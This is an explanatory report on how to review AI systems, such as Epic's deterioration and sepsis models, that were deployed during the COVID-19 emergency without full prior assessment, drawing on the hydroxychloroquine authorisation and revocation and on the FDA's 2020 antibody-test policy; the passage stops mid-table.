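# Certifying AI systems after they were deployed in an emergency

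## What it means to review an AI system that is already in use

After-the-fact review is an official assessment of a system that is already in use and that nobody fully assessed beforehand. It is often needed after an emergency, when a hospital, government agency or army is still running an AI system it adopted quickly because waiting looked worse. Someone then has to decide whether the system may stay in use. This question is current in December 2026 because US emergency authorisations for COVID-19 devices, including some AI software, are due to end on the 26th.

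In March 2020, Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, expected at least three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It was preparing a field hospital in an indoor running track for patients stable enough to move. To help identify those likely to get worse, it turned to a score from 0 to 100 made by Epic Systems, which supplies many hospitals' electronic records. Reuter reports in *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* that Epic had not designed the score for COVID-19 and that there was no peer-reviewed research on how well it worked. The field hospital never had to take the overflow, and care teams used the score for the more modest purpose of helping rapid-response teams check on patients. A year later, more than 100 hospitals were using it. Once a surge is over, the model is still in place, but the emergency is no longer a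 reason to use it without waiting for evidence of how well it works.

### What review before release checks, and how an emergency displaces it

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, set out the usual checks for federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency tests the system against the results it expects in real use. It also writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit over the existing process, data quality, likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and cost. The agency then gets comments on the assessment from a reviewer who had no part in developing the system, and a named official signs to accept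 the risk.

The European Union's equivalent is conformity assessment, which the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Annex VII*, defines as demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) listed among the then-proposed requirements a risk management system, adequate testing, and records of the main design choices and assumptions.

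An emergency can displace this kind of review in three ways:

- A regulator authorises the system on thinner evidence. Under a US emergency use authorization (EUA), a temporary permission for an unapproved medical product, it is enough that the product "may be effective".
- An official grants a waiver, which is formal permission to skip a requirement that would otherwise apply. Under the OMB memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer may do this if meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. EU law has its own exemptions, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 130* even allows for use first and a request for permission during or after it.
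- Nobody reviews the system at all. Reuter surveyed 80 hospitals and got 26 replies. Twelve had used machine learning or automated decision tools in their pandemic response. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical regulator, had cleared none of the models that the hospitals built themselves, and most of the tools they got from outside had gone through no regulatory review either. This was often lawful, since the FDA does not require clearance for some software that supports clinicians' decisions.

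Physicians who went ahead said they could not wait for validation, which can take months or years, KFF Health News reported in *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’*. But the three routes leave a later reviewer in different positions. An authorisation or a waiver produces a document that identifies the product and gives some justification. OMB's waivers must also be certified every year, and the agency must report the evidence for each one to OMB within 30 days. If there was no review, there may be no such document and no set date for reviewing the system.

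### Three questions for the reviewer

The reviewer has to establish exactly what was deployed, how it performed, and whether it should stay in use. Someone reviewing a system before release asks much the same questions, but they are harder to answer after deployment.

A reviewer cannot tell from a product's name exactly what was deployed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains that Epic offers its models either as they come or adjusted with a hospital's own data, so two hospitals with "the same" model may be running different ones. The reviewed studies of Epic's sepsis model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, also used three different alert thresholds. A reviewer therefore needs to know the version, the threshold, which patients staff used the model on and what action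 an alert was supposed to trigger. All of these may have changed since the first day.

Records of how an agency used an AI system may never have existed. In August 2026 the US National Archives issued guidance under which an agency's use of AI does not automatically create a federal record, as Graham (2026) reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Will (2026) noted in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. Agencies list their AI uses in a yearly inventory, but under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) they have to report a retired use only once and may omit it from later inventories. The EU's AI Act has a partial safeguard that applies only after a serious incident, in a passage that the law firm Hannes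 Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER IX*. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

### Measuring performance

Four terms recur in every case that follows, and real figures make them easier to grasp. Patel and colleagues list a 2021 study of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan, where 6.6% of patients had sepsis. Applied to 1,000 patients, its results come out like this:

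| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model flags 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It correctly raises no alert for 775 of the 934 patients without sepsis, a specificity of 83%. Of its 181 alerts, 22 are correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. The overall percentage of correct answers would be misleading here, because the model is right about 797 of the 1,000 patients, while a model that never raised an alert would be right about 934 and find no sepsis.

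Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If sepsis were half as common and the model no better or worse at spotting it, only about 6% of alerts would be correct. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* (Castro, McCoy and Perlis, 2021) reports a similar drop when a model built on first-wave COVID-19 patients was applied unchanged to 2,892 later ones at the same six hospitals. Deaths had fallen from 11.1% of patients to 5.8%, and the positive predictive value for death fell from 0.46 to 0.22. The model's AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random non-case, fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A reviewer who saw only the AUC would have missed that alerts had become about half as likely to be correct.

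External validation means testing a model on data from places or times that its developers did not use. The C-19 index, a model that predicts who will need hospital care for COVID-19, shows why this matters. Its developers built it from older Americans' pre-pandemic records and offered it to the public before peer review. It had an AUC of 0.73 on their data, but when Reps, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested it on COVID-19 patients in *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network*, it scored 0.56 in South Korea, 0.53 in the United States and 0.36 in Spain, which is worse than guessing. They advised against using it.

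A careful reviewer could also meet these problems before release, but only a system already in use has been changing the outcomes the reviewer would use to judge it. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the data, so the model scores worse when the treatment works better.

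The error can also run the other way, where it is harder to see. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them. It keeps the therapy for patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and that, when everyone got the therapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow group still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. Twenty more people die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

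van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is no freak case, at least in a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. A rise in AUC after deployment can go with harm or with benefit. Which of the two it is depends on whether the predicted outcome is a good or a bad one and on what the hospital did before. They also show that if a model's risk estimates match what happens to patients both before and after it starts to guide treatment, then it has changed nothing and is useless for that purpose. For a reviewer the practical consequence is awkward: recent accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how staff treated patients before the system arrived, and that may be just what nobody wrote down.

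### Deciding whether it should stay

Even with a sound accuracy figure, reviewers must still decide whether the system is accurate enough for its intended use. At Michigan Medicine, researchers tested the Epic score on more than 300 COVID-19 patients and found a threshold below which 90% would not need intensive care. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee responsible, asked whether that was enough to make a decision on and answered, "We didn't think so." The same figure might have been good enough for deciding which patient a nurse should visit first.

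The reviewer also needs a baseline for comparison. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the usefulness of an AI system as the change in what a person can do because of it, measured against either that person before the system came or the same person working without it now. After a few years these two baselines can differ, since people lose skills they stop practising. Refusing a new system leaves things as they were, but withdrawing an old one may leave staff with a procedure they no longer remember or have the people to run, so the reviewer has to count the harm of removal as well as the harm of use.

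### Where the evidence can come from

Four sources remain open to a reviewer, and each has a characteristic weakness.

Records made at the time, such as logs of scores and alerts, test results, contracts and notes of who approved what, are the best evidence of what was deployed. They are strongest when somebody planned for evaluation from the start, as the developers of one COVID-19 admission tool did. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* covers 4,322 emergency visits before that tool went live and 11,348 after, and the outcomes measured include deaths in hospital. Such planning seems to be unusual. Checks on clinical AI after deployment are often manual and sporadic, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

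Replay means running the deployed version on stored inputs and comparing its outputs with what happened. It can fill gaps in the logs and show how the system treated groups that nobody looked at separately. But it requires the old version, which a vendor may not have kept or may refuse to share. Reps and colleagues could test only the simplest of the three C-19 models, partly because the developers had never published one of the others. Replay also cannot undo the feedback problem, because the system had already affected the patients whose outcomes were stored.

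New tests avoid some of this. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which wards or hospitals use the model and compare patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues regard randomised trials as the gold standard but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. If the system is already in use, such a trial also means switching it off in some places. A less demanding design is regression discontinuity, which *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts to models that keep changing. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be nearly alike except that only the first group triggered the alert. The result holds mainly for patients near the threshold. A reviewer could use either design to find out whether the system helps. Hundreds of hospitals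 use Epic's deterioration score, yet *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* found few rigorous studies of whether early warning scores of this kind improve patients' outcomes.

A system's owner usually starts by offering its service history, the record of its past operation, and points out that it has run for three years and nothing terrible has happened. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses driverless cars to explain what is wrong with this. A count of crashes means little without the number of miles driven and the kind of roads, and because severe crashes are rare, showing a difference in safety can take hundreds of millions of miles. The operator, which has an interest in the result, usually holds the mileage data. The same applies to a hospital score or a fraud detector. If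 nobody counted how often it ran or recorded the cases it missed, more years of use do not supply those figures.

### Partial rules and borrowed precedents

No regulator appears to have a general procedure for reviewing AI that went into use during an emergency. The OMB memorandum, which covers "new and existing AI", comes closest. It gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the required practices for each high-impact use, and it requires them to "safely discontinue" any use that falls short. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, asked 28 agencies about their compliance. *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that some had complied, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, while a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Others had reclassified some of their uses, and a use that no longer counts as high-impact can continue without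 meeting the requirements.

The memorandum covers less than its wording suggests. It binds only federal agencies, excludes national security systems, and has each agency review itself. It sets the same practices for existing systems as for new ones, starting with "pre-deployment testing", and offers no method for reconstructing lost records or judging a model that has altered its own results.

Guidance on this subject therefore comes from partial rules like this one and from analogies with other regulated products. The analogies are imperfect because an AI system can change version overnight, unlike a drug, and can alter the conditions it operates in, unlike an aircraft. But regulators of medicines, diagnostic tests and aircraft have had to make this decision about products already in use, and they recorded the evidence they relied on.

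## Hydroxychloroquine: authorised in March 2020, withdrawn in June

Hydroxychloroquine is a decades-old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On 28 March 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation (EUA) that let hospitals give it, and the closely related drug chloroquine, to some COVID-19 patients. The agency revoked the EUA on 15 June. Its twelve-page memorandum explaining the decision (FDA, 2020) reviewed the arguments it had accepted in March, the reports hospitals had sent in since, and the early results of a large British trial. The memorandum shows which evidence was still useful after eleven weeks of treatment.

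### How an emergency authorisation works

The power to authorise medical products in an emergency comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code. The section covers devices as well as drugs, so it also applies to the AI software whose COVID-19 authorisations are due to end this month.

The process begins with a declaration by the Secretary of Health and Human Services that circumstances justify emergency authorisations. The declaration needs a prior finding, for example of a public health emergency that could affect national security. For COVID-19 the Secretary made that finding on 4 February 2020 and the declaration for drugs on 27 March, a day before the hydroxychloroquine EUA. The FDA, acting for the Secretary, may then authorise a particular product if it concludes that:

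- the disease is serious or life-threatening;
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the scientific evidence available, that the product "may be effective";
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

Evidence from controlled trials counts "if available", so the FDA can issue an EUA without any trial. The word "potential" also lets the FDA give weight to a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

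The FDA then attaches conditions. Doctors and patients must be told that the product has only emergency authorisation and how much about it is unknown, and patients must be told that they can refuse it. For an unapproved product, the FDA must also require reports of adverse events, as far as practicable. For a new use of an approved drug, such as hydroxychloroquine's, the FDA can choose whether to require them. In both cases it can also choose whether to require data on whether the product works, even if millions of people receive it. By law, use under an EUA does not count as a clinical investigation.

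An EUA lasts until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it, and the agency must review it periodically. The FDA can revoke an EUA if the emergency no longer exists, the product no longer meets the criteria for authorisation, or other circumstances make revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety. It used the second ground for hydroxychloroquine. This required the FDA to conclude that it was no longer reasonable to believe the drug might work at an acceptable risk, but not to prove that the drug was useless or dangerous.

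### The evidence on 28 March

The FDA had three pieces of evidence that chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine might work. Both drugs acted against the virus in laboratory cell cultures, apparently at concentrations that safe doses could reach. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described clinical improvement and faster clearance of the virus with chloroquine, compared with an unspecified control group. A French survey of 20 patients found that viral load fell over six days on hydroxychloroquine, compared with a non-randomised control group. The FDA inferred from experience with other viral illnesses that patients with less virus might recover better. It also noted that guidelines in China and Korea recommended the drugs and that their side effects, including heart rhythm disturbances, were well known from decades of use.

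The evidence for the authorisation was thin even by emergency standards. BioCentury's *Despite lack of controlled data, FDA authorizes use of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine* (2020) observed that the FDA had rarely if ever approved a drug solely on anecdotal data. The agency's internal review, which became public only after BuzzFeed News sued for it, described "minimal data". BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA’s authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020) reports that the review did not indicate how the FDA had decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

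One explanation is that the EUA was meant to limit the drug's use. Rick Bright then headed BARDA, the federal agency that formally requested the authorisation. He later filed a whistleblower complaint. According to BioPharma Dive's summary, he said the health department's top lawyer had ordered on 23 March that donated chloroquine be made widely available through an expanded access programme. Bright said that he and Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, pushed for an EUA instead because it would keep the drug inside hospitals. Bright gave this account in a dispute over his removal, but the terms of the EUA are consistent with it. The authorisation letter, FDA's *Request for Emergency Use Authorization For Use of Chloroquine Phosphate or Hydroxychloroquine* (2020), covered only supplies from the federal stockpile. Doctors could give them only to hospital patients weighing at least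 50 kg for whom a clinical trial was unavailable or not feasible.

The letter's requirements for collecting evidence were much weaker. Hospitals were to keep patient information "as feasible" and would have to report outcomes only "if and when" the government set up a system for doing so.

### What the FDA concluded when it looked again

FDA pharmacologists first reviewed the laboratory argument that ordinary doses would work. It relied on the EC50, the concentration at which a drug produces half its maximum effect against a virus. Published papers had compared the EC50 in cell cultures with the much higher concentrations the drugs reach in lung tissue. But the EC50 figures measured drug in the fluid around the cells, while these drugs build up inside cells. The reviewers argued that the EC50 should instead be compared with the concentration of free drug in a patient's plasma, which should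 be about the same as in the fluid around lung cells. On that basis, the authorised doses would produce concentrations well below the EC50, and doses large enough to work would be too toxic. The reviewers added that if the drugs helped by calming the immune system, that benefit would not depend on reaching the EC50.

This review, filed on 15 May, rested mainly on papers the agency had already relied on in March. The reviewers needed time that the agency had not taken before authorising the drug, but they did not need to enrol new patients.

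The best evidence also did not support the claim that the drugs cleared the virus faster. It came from Tang, Cao and colleagues (2020), who, in *Hydroxychloroquine in patients with mainly mild to moderate coronavirus disease 2019*, randomly assigned 150 patients in 16 Chinese treatment centres to hydroxychloroquine plus standard care or to standard care alone. The estimated chance of testing negative within 28 days was 85.4% with the drug and 81.3% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 10.3 percentage points worse with the drug to 18.5 points better. Adverse events affected 30% of those who took the drug and 9% of those who did not.

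The researchers had planned for about 360 patients but ran out of new cases as China's outbreak receded, and patients entered the trial on average more than 16 days after their symptoms began. The trial could not rule out a moderate effect on the virus and was far too small to measure any effect on deaths. Its interim analysis took place on 14 March, two weeks before the EUA, but the *BMJ* did not publish the results until 14 May.

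The FDA also cited new US treatment guidelines, which advised against using the drugs in hospital patients outside trials. The guidelines were probably its least independent evidence, since the panels that wrote them were reading the same studies.

### RECOVERY

The evidence on deaths came from RECOVERY, a trial of several COVID-19 treatments at 176 British hospitals. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) reports that the investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020 and enrolled their first patient ten days later. The hydroxychloroquine comparison opened on 25 March, three days before the American EUA.

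A doctor entered a patient's details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of the treatments. Twice as many patients were assigned to usual care alone as to any one drug. Staff filled in a single follow-up form when the patient died, left hospital or reached 28 days, and the trial team added data from routine health records. This kept the work light enough for wards to manage during a surge, and about 15% of all UK hospital patients with COVID-19 joined.

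Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) published the final results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

| Within 28 days | Hydroxychloroquine | Usual care | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 421 of 1,561 (27.0%) | 790 of 3,155 (25.0%) | 1.09 (0.97 to 1.23) |
| Left hospital alive | 931 of 1,561 (59.6%) | 1,983 of 3,155 (62.9%) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.98) |
| Went on a ventilator or died (patients not ventilated at the start) | 399 of 1,300 (30.7%) | 705 of 2,623 (26.9%) | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.27) |

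Of the 1,561 patients given hydroxychloroquine, 421 died, about 30 more than would have died at the usual-care death rate. Chance could explain that difference, so the trial does not show that the drug killed people, but it does exclude a worthwhile benefit. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the drug would have cut the death rate by 3%, saving less than one life per 100 patients.

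The drug's failure was also hard to blame on too low a dose, because the investigators had chosen one meant to bring drug levels as high as was safely possible. Doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, which can distort subjective measures such as reported symptoms but is less likely to distort a count of deaths.

In June the FDA had only preliminary figures, with follow-up complete for just over 80% of patients. Of the patients given hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% had died, compared with 23.5% of those given usual care. The agency found these figures persuasive, and the final ones barely differ.

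### Why treatment records could not answer the question

By 22 May the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million seven-day courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local health authorities, more than 1,500 for every patient who received the drug in the RECOVERY trial. The FDA did not know how many courses had reached hospitals. An online form for reporting outcomes existed by then, and the fact sheets told prescribers to use it, but by 26 May it had produced reports on 1,763 patients. Pink Sheet's *Missing Data* concluded that "almost no one followed the rules." The patient's sex was missing from 41.7% of the reports. One report was for a patient on chloroquine, although the agency later said it understood that the stockpile had never distributed chloroquine.

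These reports could not show whether the drug helped or harmed patients because they had no comparison group, and more reports of the same kind would not have fixed that. Of the patients reported, 31.7% had died. That rate makes the drug look deadly next to the 25.0% in RECOVERY's usual-care group, but ineffective next to the roughly 30% that Horby and colleagues gave for all UK hospital patients with COVID-19. Since 62% of the reported patients had been severely or critically ill to begin with, one could also argue that the drug had saved some of them.

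In safety reports, FDA staff found 109 cases of serious heart problems in people who had taken hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine for COVID-19, 25 of them fatal. In 84% of the 109 cases, the patient was also taking another medicine that can disturb heart rhythm in the same way. Only five of all the cases the staff collected mentioned the emergency use authorisation. The staff could tell from the reports that there was a danger, but they could not work out how common such problems were because nobody knew how many people had taken the drugs.

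Some studies used hospital records to compare treated and untreated patients, but doctors had chosen who got the drug. It would look harmful if they gave it mainly to sicker patients, and beneficial if they withheld it from the frailest. Researchers can adjust for the differences that hospitals recorded, but not for the rest. FDA reviewers examined 11 such studies, found the results on effectiveness inconsistent, and judged the data too poor to use. They had also assessed a much larger study drawn from a multinational registry, which was published on 22 May and retracted on 5 June.

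Random assignment takes the choice of who gets the drug away from doctors. Any difference between two large groups then comes from the drug or from chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce. But the trial had to run during the emergency. Tang and colleagues ran out of patients to enrol when cases fell, while RECOVERY was enrolling more than 400 a day, across all its treatments, at the April peak. If a regulator waits for the crisis to pass before asking for a trial, there may be no patients left to enrol.

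### How the withdrawal worked

The revocation took effect on the day of the letter, and no new patient could start the drug under the EUA. Patients already taking it could finish, because Section 564 keeps an authorisation in effect for anyone who has already received the product, to the extent that the attending physician finds it necessary. FDA confirmed this in its *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) but said it did not recommend the drugs for hospital patients outside a trial. RECOVERY's investigators had been firmer, advising that patients taking hydroxychloroquine in the trial should stop.

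The exception had little downside because a course lasted about a week, so continued use would soon end by itself. A hospital's use of a risk score has no natural end, so a regulator that wanted to copy this arrangement for software would have to set an end date.

The revocation ended a supply programme and the FDA's endorsement of hydroxychloroquine, but it did not ban the drug. Companies could keep shipping the remaining hydroxychloroquine because it had approved uses, whereas the stockpile's chloroquine had none and could no longer enter interstate commerce. Doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 "off label", meaning for a use the FDA has not approved. The Health Secretary, Alex Azar, even seemed to present the revocation as opening the way to broader use, according to Pink Sheet's *Hydroxychloroquine EUA Is First Rx Victim Of Hahn’s ‘Move Fast, Course Correct’*.

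### Did the authorisation help or hinder trials?

In the EUA, the FDA stated a preference for clinical trials, and researchers did start more of them. Registrations of hydroxychloroquine trials rose from 0.3 a day before 28 March to 1.7 a day over the next three months, according to *Assessment of the Temporal Trajectory of Clinical Trials for COVID-19 Interventions*. The EUA may have had little to do with the increase, since publicity about the drug was growing at the same time. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* reports that one in five of the almost 700 COVID-19 trials begun in the first quarter of 2020 targeted hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, and the EUA came only three days before that quarter ended.

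*COVID-19 prevention and treatment* argues that premature official statements made it harder to recruit patients for trials, because patients asked why a trial might deny them a drug that authorities recommended elsewhere, or why it might give them one that authorities had advised against. In a group of 1,376 patients admitted to hospital in New York City in March and April, 59% received hydroxychloroquine. A placebo-controlled trial backed by the US government had enrolled just over 400 of its planned 510 patients when the authorisation was revoked.

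The government shipped 2.4 million courses without setting up any way to learn from their use. This is a stronger criticism than the claim that the EUA stopped trials from starting, which the evidence does not show. Section 564 would have allowed the FDA to require data collection from the first day. RECOVERY had a simple form and a working system in ten days, though it could use the linked records of a national health service, which the United States lacks.

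### Was 79 days fast or slow?

The FDA acted quickly after the RECOVERY trial's result. The investigators announced it on 5 June and sent the agency figures on 10 June, and the FDA revoked the authorisation five days later. CIDRAP's *FDA revokes emergency use for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine* reports that the Infectious Diseases Society of America supported the decision. The agency's defenders think an EUA should work this way, with the FDA acting early on what is known and reversing its decision when better data arrive.

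Critics object that early authorisation is not easy to withdraw. According to *Transparency too little, too late*, news reports and presidential tweets called the EUA an "approval", which led people to overestimate how well the drug worked. The article also faults the FDA for not sharing its reasoning with outside experts who could have tested it. Others thought the agency was too strict. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons sued to have the drug released without restrictions, as FDAnews' *Doctors Sue FDA, HHS Over Hydroxychloroquine Restrictions* reports.

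The FDA looks slower when judged by its own files. On 24 April it warned the public against using the drugs outside hospitals or trials because of heart risks. By 15 May, day 48, Tang and colleagues had published their trial and the agency's pharmacologists had rejected the laboratory argument, so the March decision had lost both its main supports. The legal test was only whether it was still reasonable to believe that the drug might work. Revoking the EUA need not have ended the trials, because, according to the FDA's own memorandum, an EUA has to meet a stricter standard than the uncertainty that justifies continuing a trial. An earlier revocation seems defensible in law, but it would have rested on a calculation and a trial of 150 people, at a time when the President was still promoting the drug.

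That pressure continued after June. A report by the Democratic majority of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis included emails in which a White House adviser described drafting a request for a new EUA and choosing the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit to submit it. Stephen Hahn, then FDA commissioner, told the subcommittee that some of the pressure on him over the drug had been inappropriate. Henry Ford filed the request on 6 July, and the FDA denied it around 10 August.

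The new request was for prevention and early treatment, which RECOVERY had not tested. The FDA already knew of a placebo-controlled trial of prevention that had found no significant protection after exposure, although it relied mostly on symptoms that participants reported themselves. A British trial called PRINCIPLE could have shown whether early treatment worked for patients outside hospital, but regulators closed its hydroxychloroquine arm early for reasons external to the trial. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* reports that too few patients had been admitted to hospital or died by then to show whether the drug made a difference.

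## COVID-19 antibody tests: sold first and tested afterwards

An antibody test checks a person's blood for proteins that the immune system makes against a virus. The relevant ones are IgM, which forms 5 to 10 days after infection with the COVID-19 virus, and IgG, which takes 7 to 10 days or longer. Because of this delay, a test can show that someone has had the virus but is poor at detecting a current infection. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests in the United States before it had seen any data on them. It began requiring data seven weeks later.

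Antibody tests were easier to review than hydroxychloroquine, at least in principle, because reviewers did not need a large trial in the middle of an epidemic. A laboratory can measure a test's accuracy at any time with a box of kits and some stored blood whose status it already knows.

### The March policy

Two FDA officials later described the policy in the *New England Journal of Medicine*: Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, who ran its diagnostics office. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reprints long excerpts. From 16 March 2020 a company could sell an antibody test without an EUA if:

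- it had validated the test itself;
- it had notified the FDA;
- reports of results stated that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that nobody should use it to diagnose or rule out a current infection.

Only laboratories with a federal certificate for high-complexity testing could use these tests. Tests for use at home still needed an EUA, as did tests for use in any doctor's office that wasn't covered by a laboratory's certificate.

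The FDA thought it could be more flexible with antibody tests than with tests for the virus itself, because antibody tests were not meant to diagnose anyone. It also wanted early answers about how far the virus had spread and whether antibodies gave immunity, according to Shah and Shuren's *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, the agency's own explanation.

By the end of March, 37 commercial manufacturers had notified the FDA of their tests, and by the end of April 164 had, according to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*. The agency listed these tests on its website. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021), in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, a case study from Johns Hopkins University, argue that this confused buyers and made unvalidated tests seem legitimate. Some sellers even claimed that the FDA had approved their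 tests. Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it mistakenly believed would detect current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, but the real figure was close to 20%, so the test would have wrongly flagged about four in five people without antibodies.

The tests did not stay restricted to expert laboratories, partly because demand was so high. Officials promoted them as a way to reopen the economy, and West and colleagues counted 45 mentions of antibody testing in White House briefings. Oakes (2021), in *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*, adds that the administration required insurers to cover the tests at no cost to patients, including for uses that science did not support.

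The FDA's policy was also unclear about where the tests could be used. It described them as intended for laboratories and for health workers "at the point of care". Javitt, Gibbs and colleagues (2020) say in *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* that companies reasonably took this to include doctors' offices and drive-through sites. The agency corrected them in a Q&A on its website, which some companies missed. Javitt and colleagues are lawyers who represent test makers, but the ambiguity they describe is real.

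### The review that began in May

The FDA changed the policy on 4 May, after criticism in the press and in Congress. Commercial manufacturers now had to submit an EUA request, with their validation data, within 10 business days of notifying the agency or of the new policy, whichever came later. They could keep selling while the FDA reviewed the request.

For the first time, the agency also set a minimum sensitivity of 90% and a minimum specificity of 95%, measured on at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples. For individual antibodies, the minimum sensitivity was 90% for IgG but only 70% for IgM. Shah and Shuren called the thresholds "recommendations", but Javitt and colleagues report that the FDA rejected tests that fell below its sensitivity threshold.

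A manufacturer's own data could be selective or, as the FDA found in some cases, false. The agency therefore also relied on a laboratory of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), which tested kits from different makers on a common panel of frozen blood samples. It was the first time the federal government had evaluated tests itself to inform FDA authorisations. The FDA's public data site, openFDA, describes the standard panel:

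- 30 positive samples, from patients whose infection a molecular test had confirmed. Every sample contained both IgM and IgG.
- 80 negative samples, all collected before 2020. Ten came from people with HIV, to check whether that infection caused false positives.

The negative samples gave reviewers a known right answer, which is hard to get in most after-the-fact reviews. Nobody in the United States is known to have had the virus before 2020, so a positive result on blood frozen before then is almost certainly wrong.

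Published results for six of the tests show how much they varied:

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Status listed by openFDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chembio | 82.1% (23 of 28) | 81.2% (65 of 80) | EUA revoked |
| Autobio | 93.3% (28 of 30) | 98.8% (79 of 80) | EUA revoked |
| Cellex | 76.7% (23 of 30) | 100% (80 of 80) | Maker withdrew it |
| Nantong Egens | 76.7% (23 of 30) | 50.0% (40 of 80) | Removed from list |
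| Wondfo, two evaluations combined | 100% (50 of 50) | 99.2% (126 of 127) | Maker withdrew it |
| Jiangsu Well, June 2020 | 100% (30 of 30) | 93.8% (75 of 80) | Authorised |
| Jiangsu Well, September 2020 | 100% (30 of 30) | 100% (80 of 80) | Authorised |

These figures count a result as positive if the test found either antibody, so they don't show that Autobio's test detected IgM in only 15 of the 30 positive samples. Cellex's test was the first antibody test to receive an EUA, on 1 April, yet it missed almost a quarter of the positive samples. Nantong Egens's test gave positive results for half of the people who could not have had the virus.

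Wondfo's test did very well but left the market when its maker asked the FDA to take it off the list. The FDA also removed tests whose makers had not submitted an EUA request in time, so the number of removals partly reflects paperwork and is not a count of bad tests.

The panel also had weaknesses. The NCI used only serum and plasma, though some of these tests were meant for blood from a finger prick, and its positive samples may not have had the range of antibody levels found in ordinary patients. Javitt and colleagues complain that the FDA treated the panel's results as decisive even when they conflicted with a company's own, much larger study. The two Jiangsu Well results partly support this complaint. The NCI tested kits from the same manufacturing lot on two panels. The test's specificity fell below the 95% threshold on one panel, but all its results were correct on the other.

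A panel also cannot show how clinics and laboratories used a test or which patients they chose to test. Rodriguez-Watson, Louder and colleagues did not publish their study of these questions, *Real-world performance of SARS-Cov-2 serology tests in the United States, 2020*, until February 2023.

### What the thresholds meant for a person with a positive result

Suppose that 5% of a population has antibodies, the figure openFDA uses in its own calculations, and that 10,000 people take a test that just meets both thresholds:

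| | Antibodies | No antibodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
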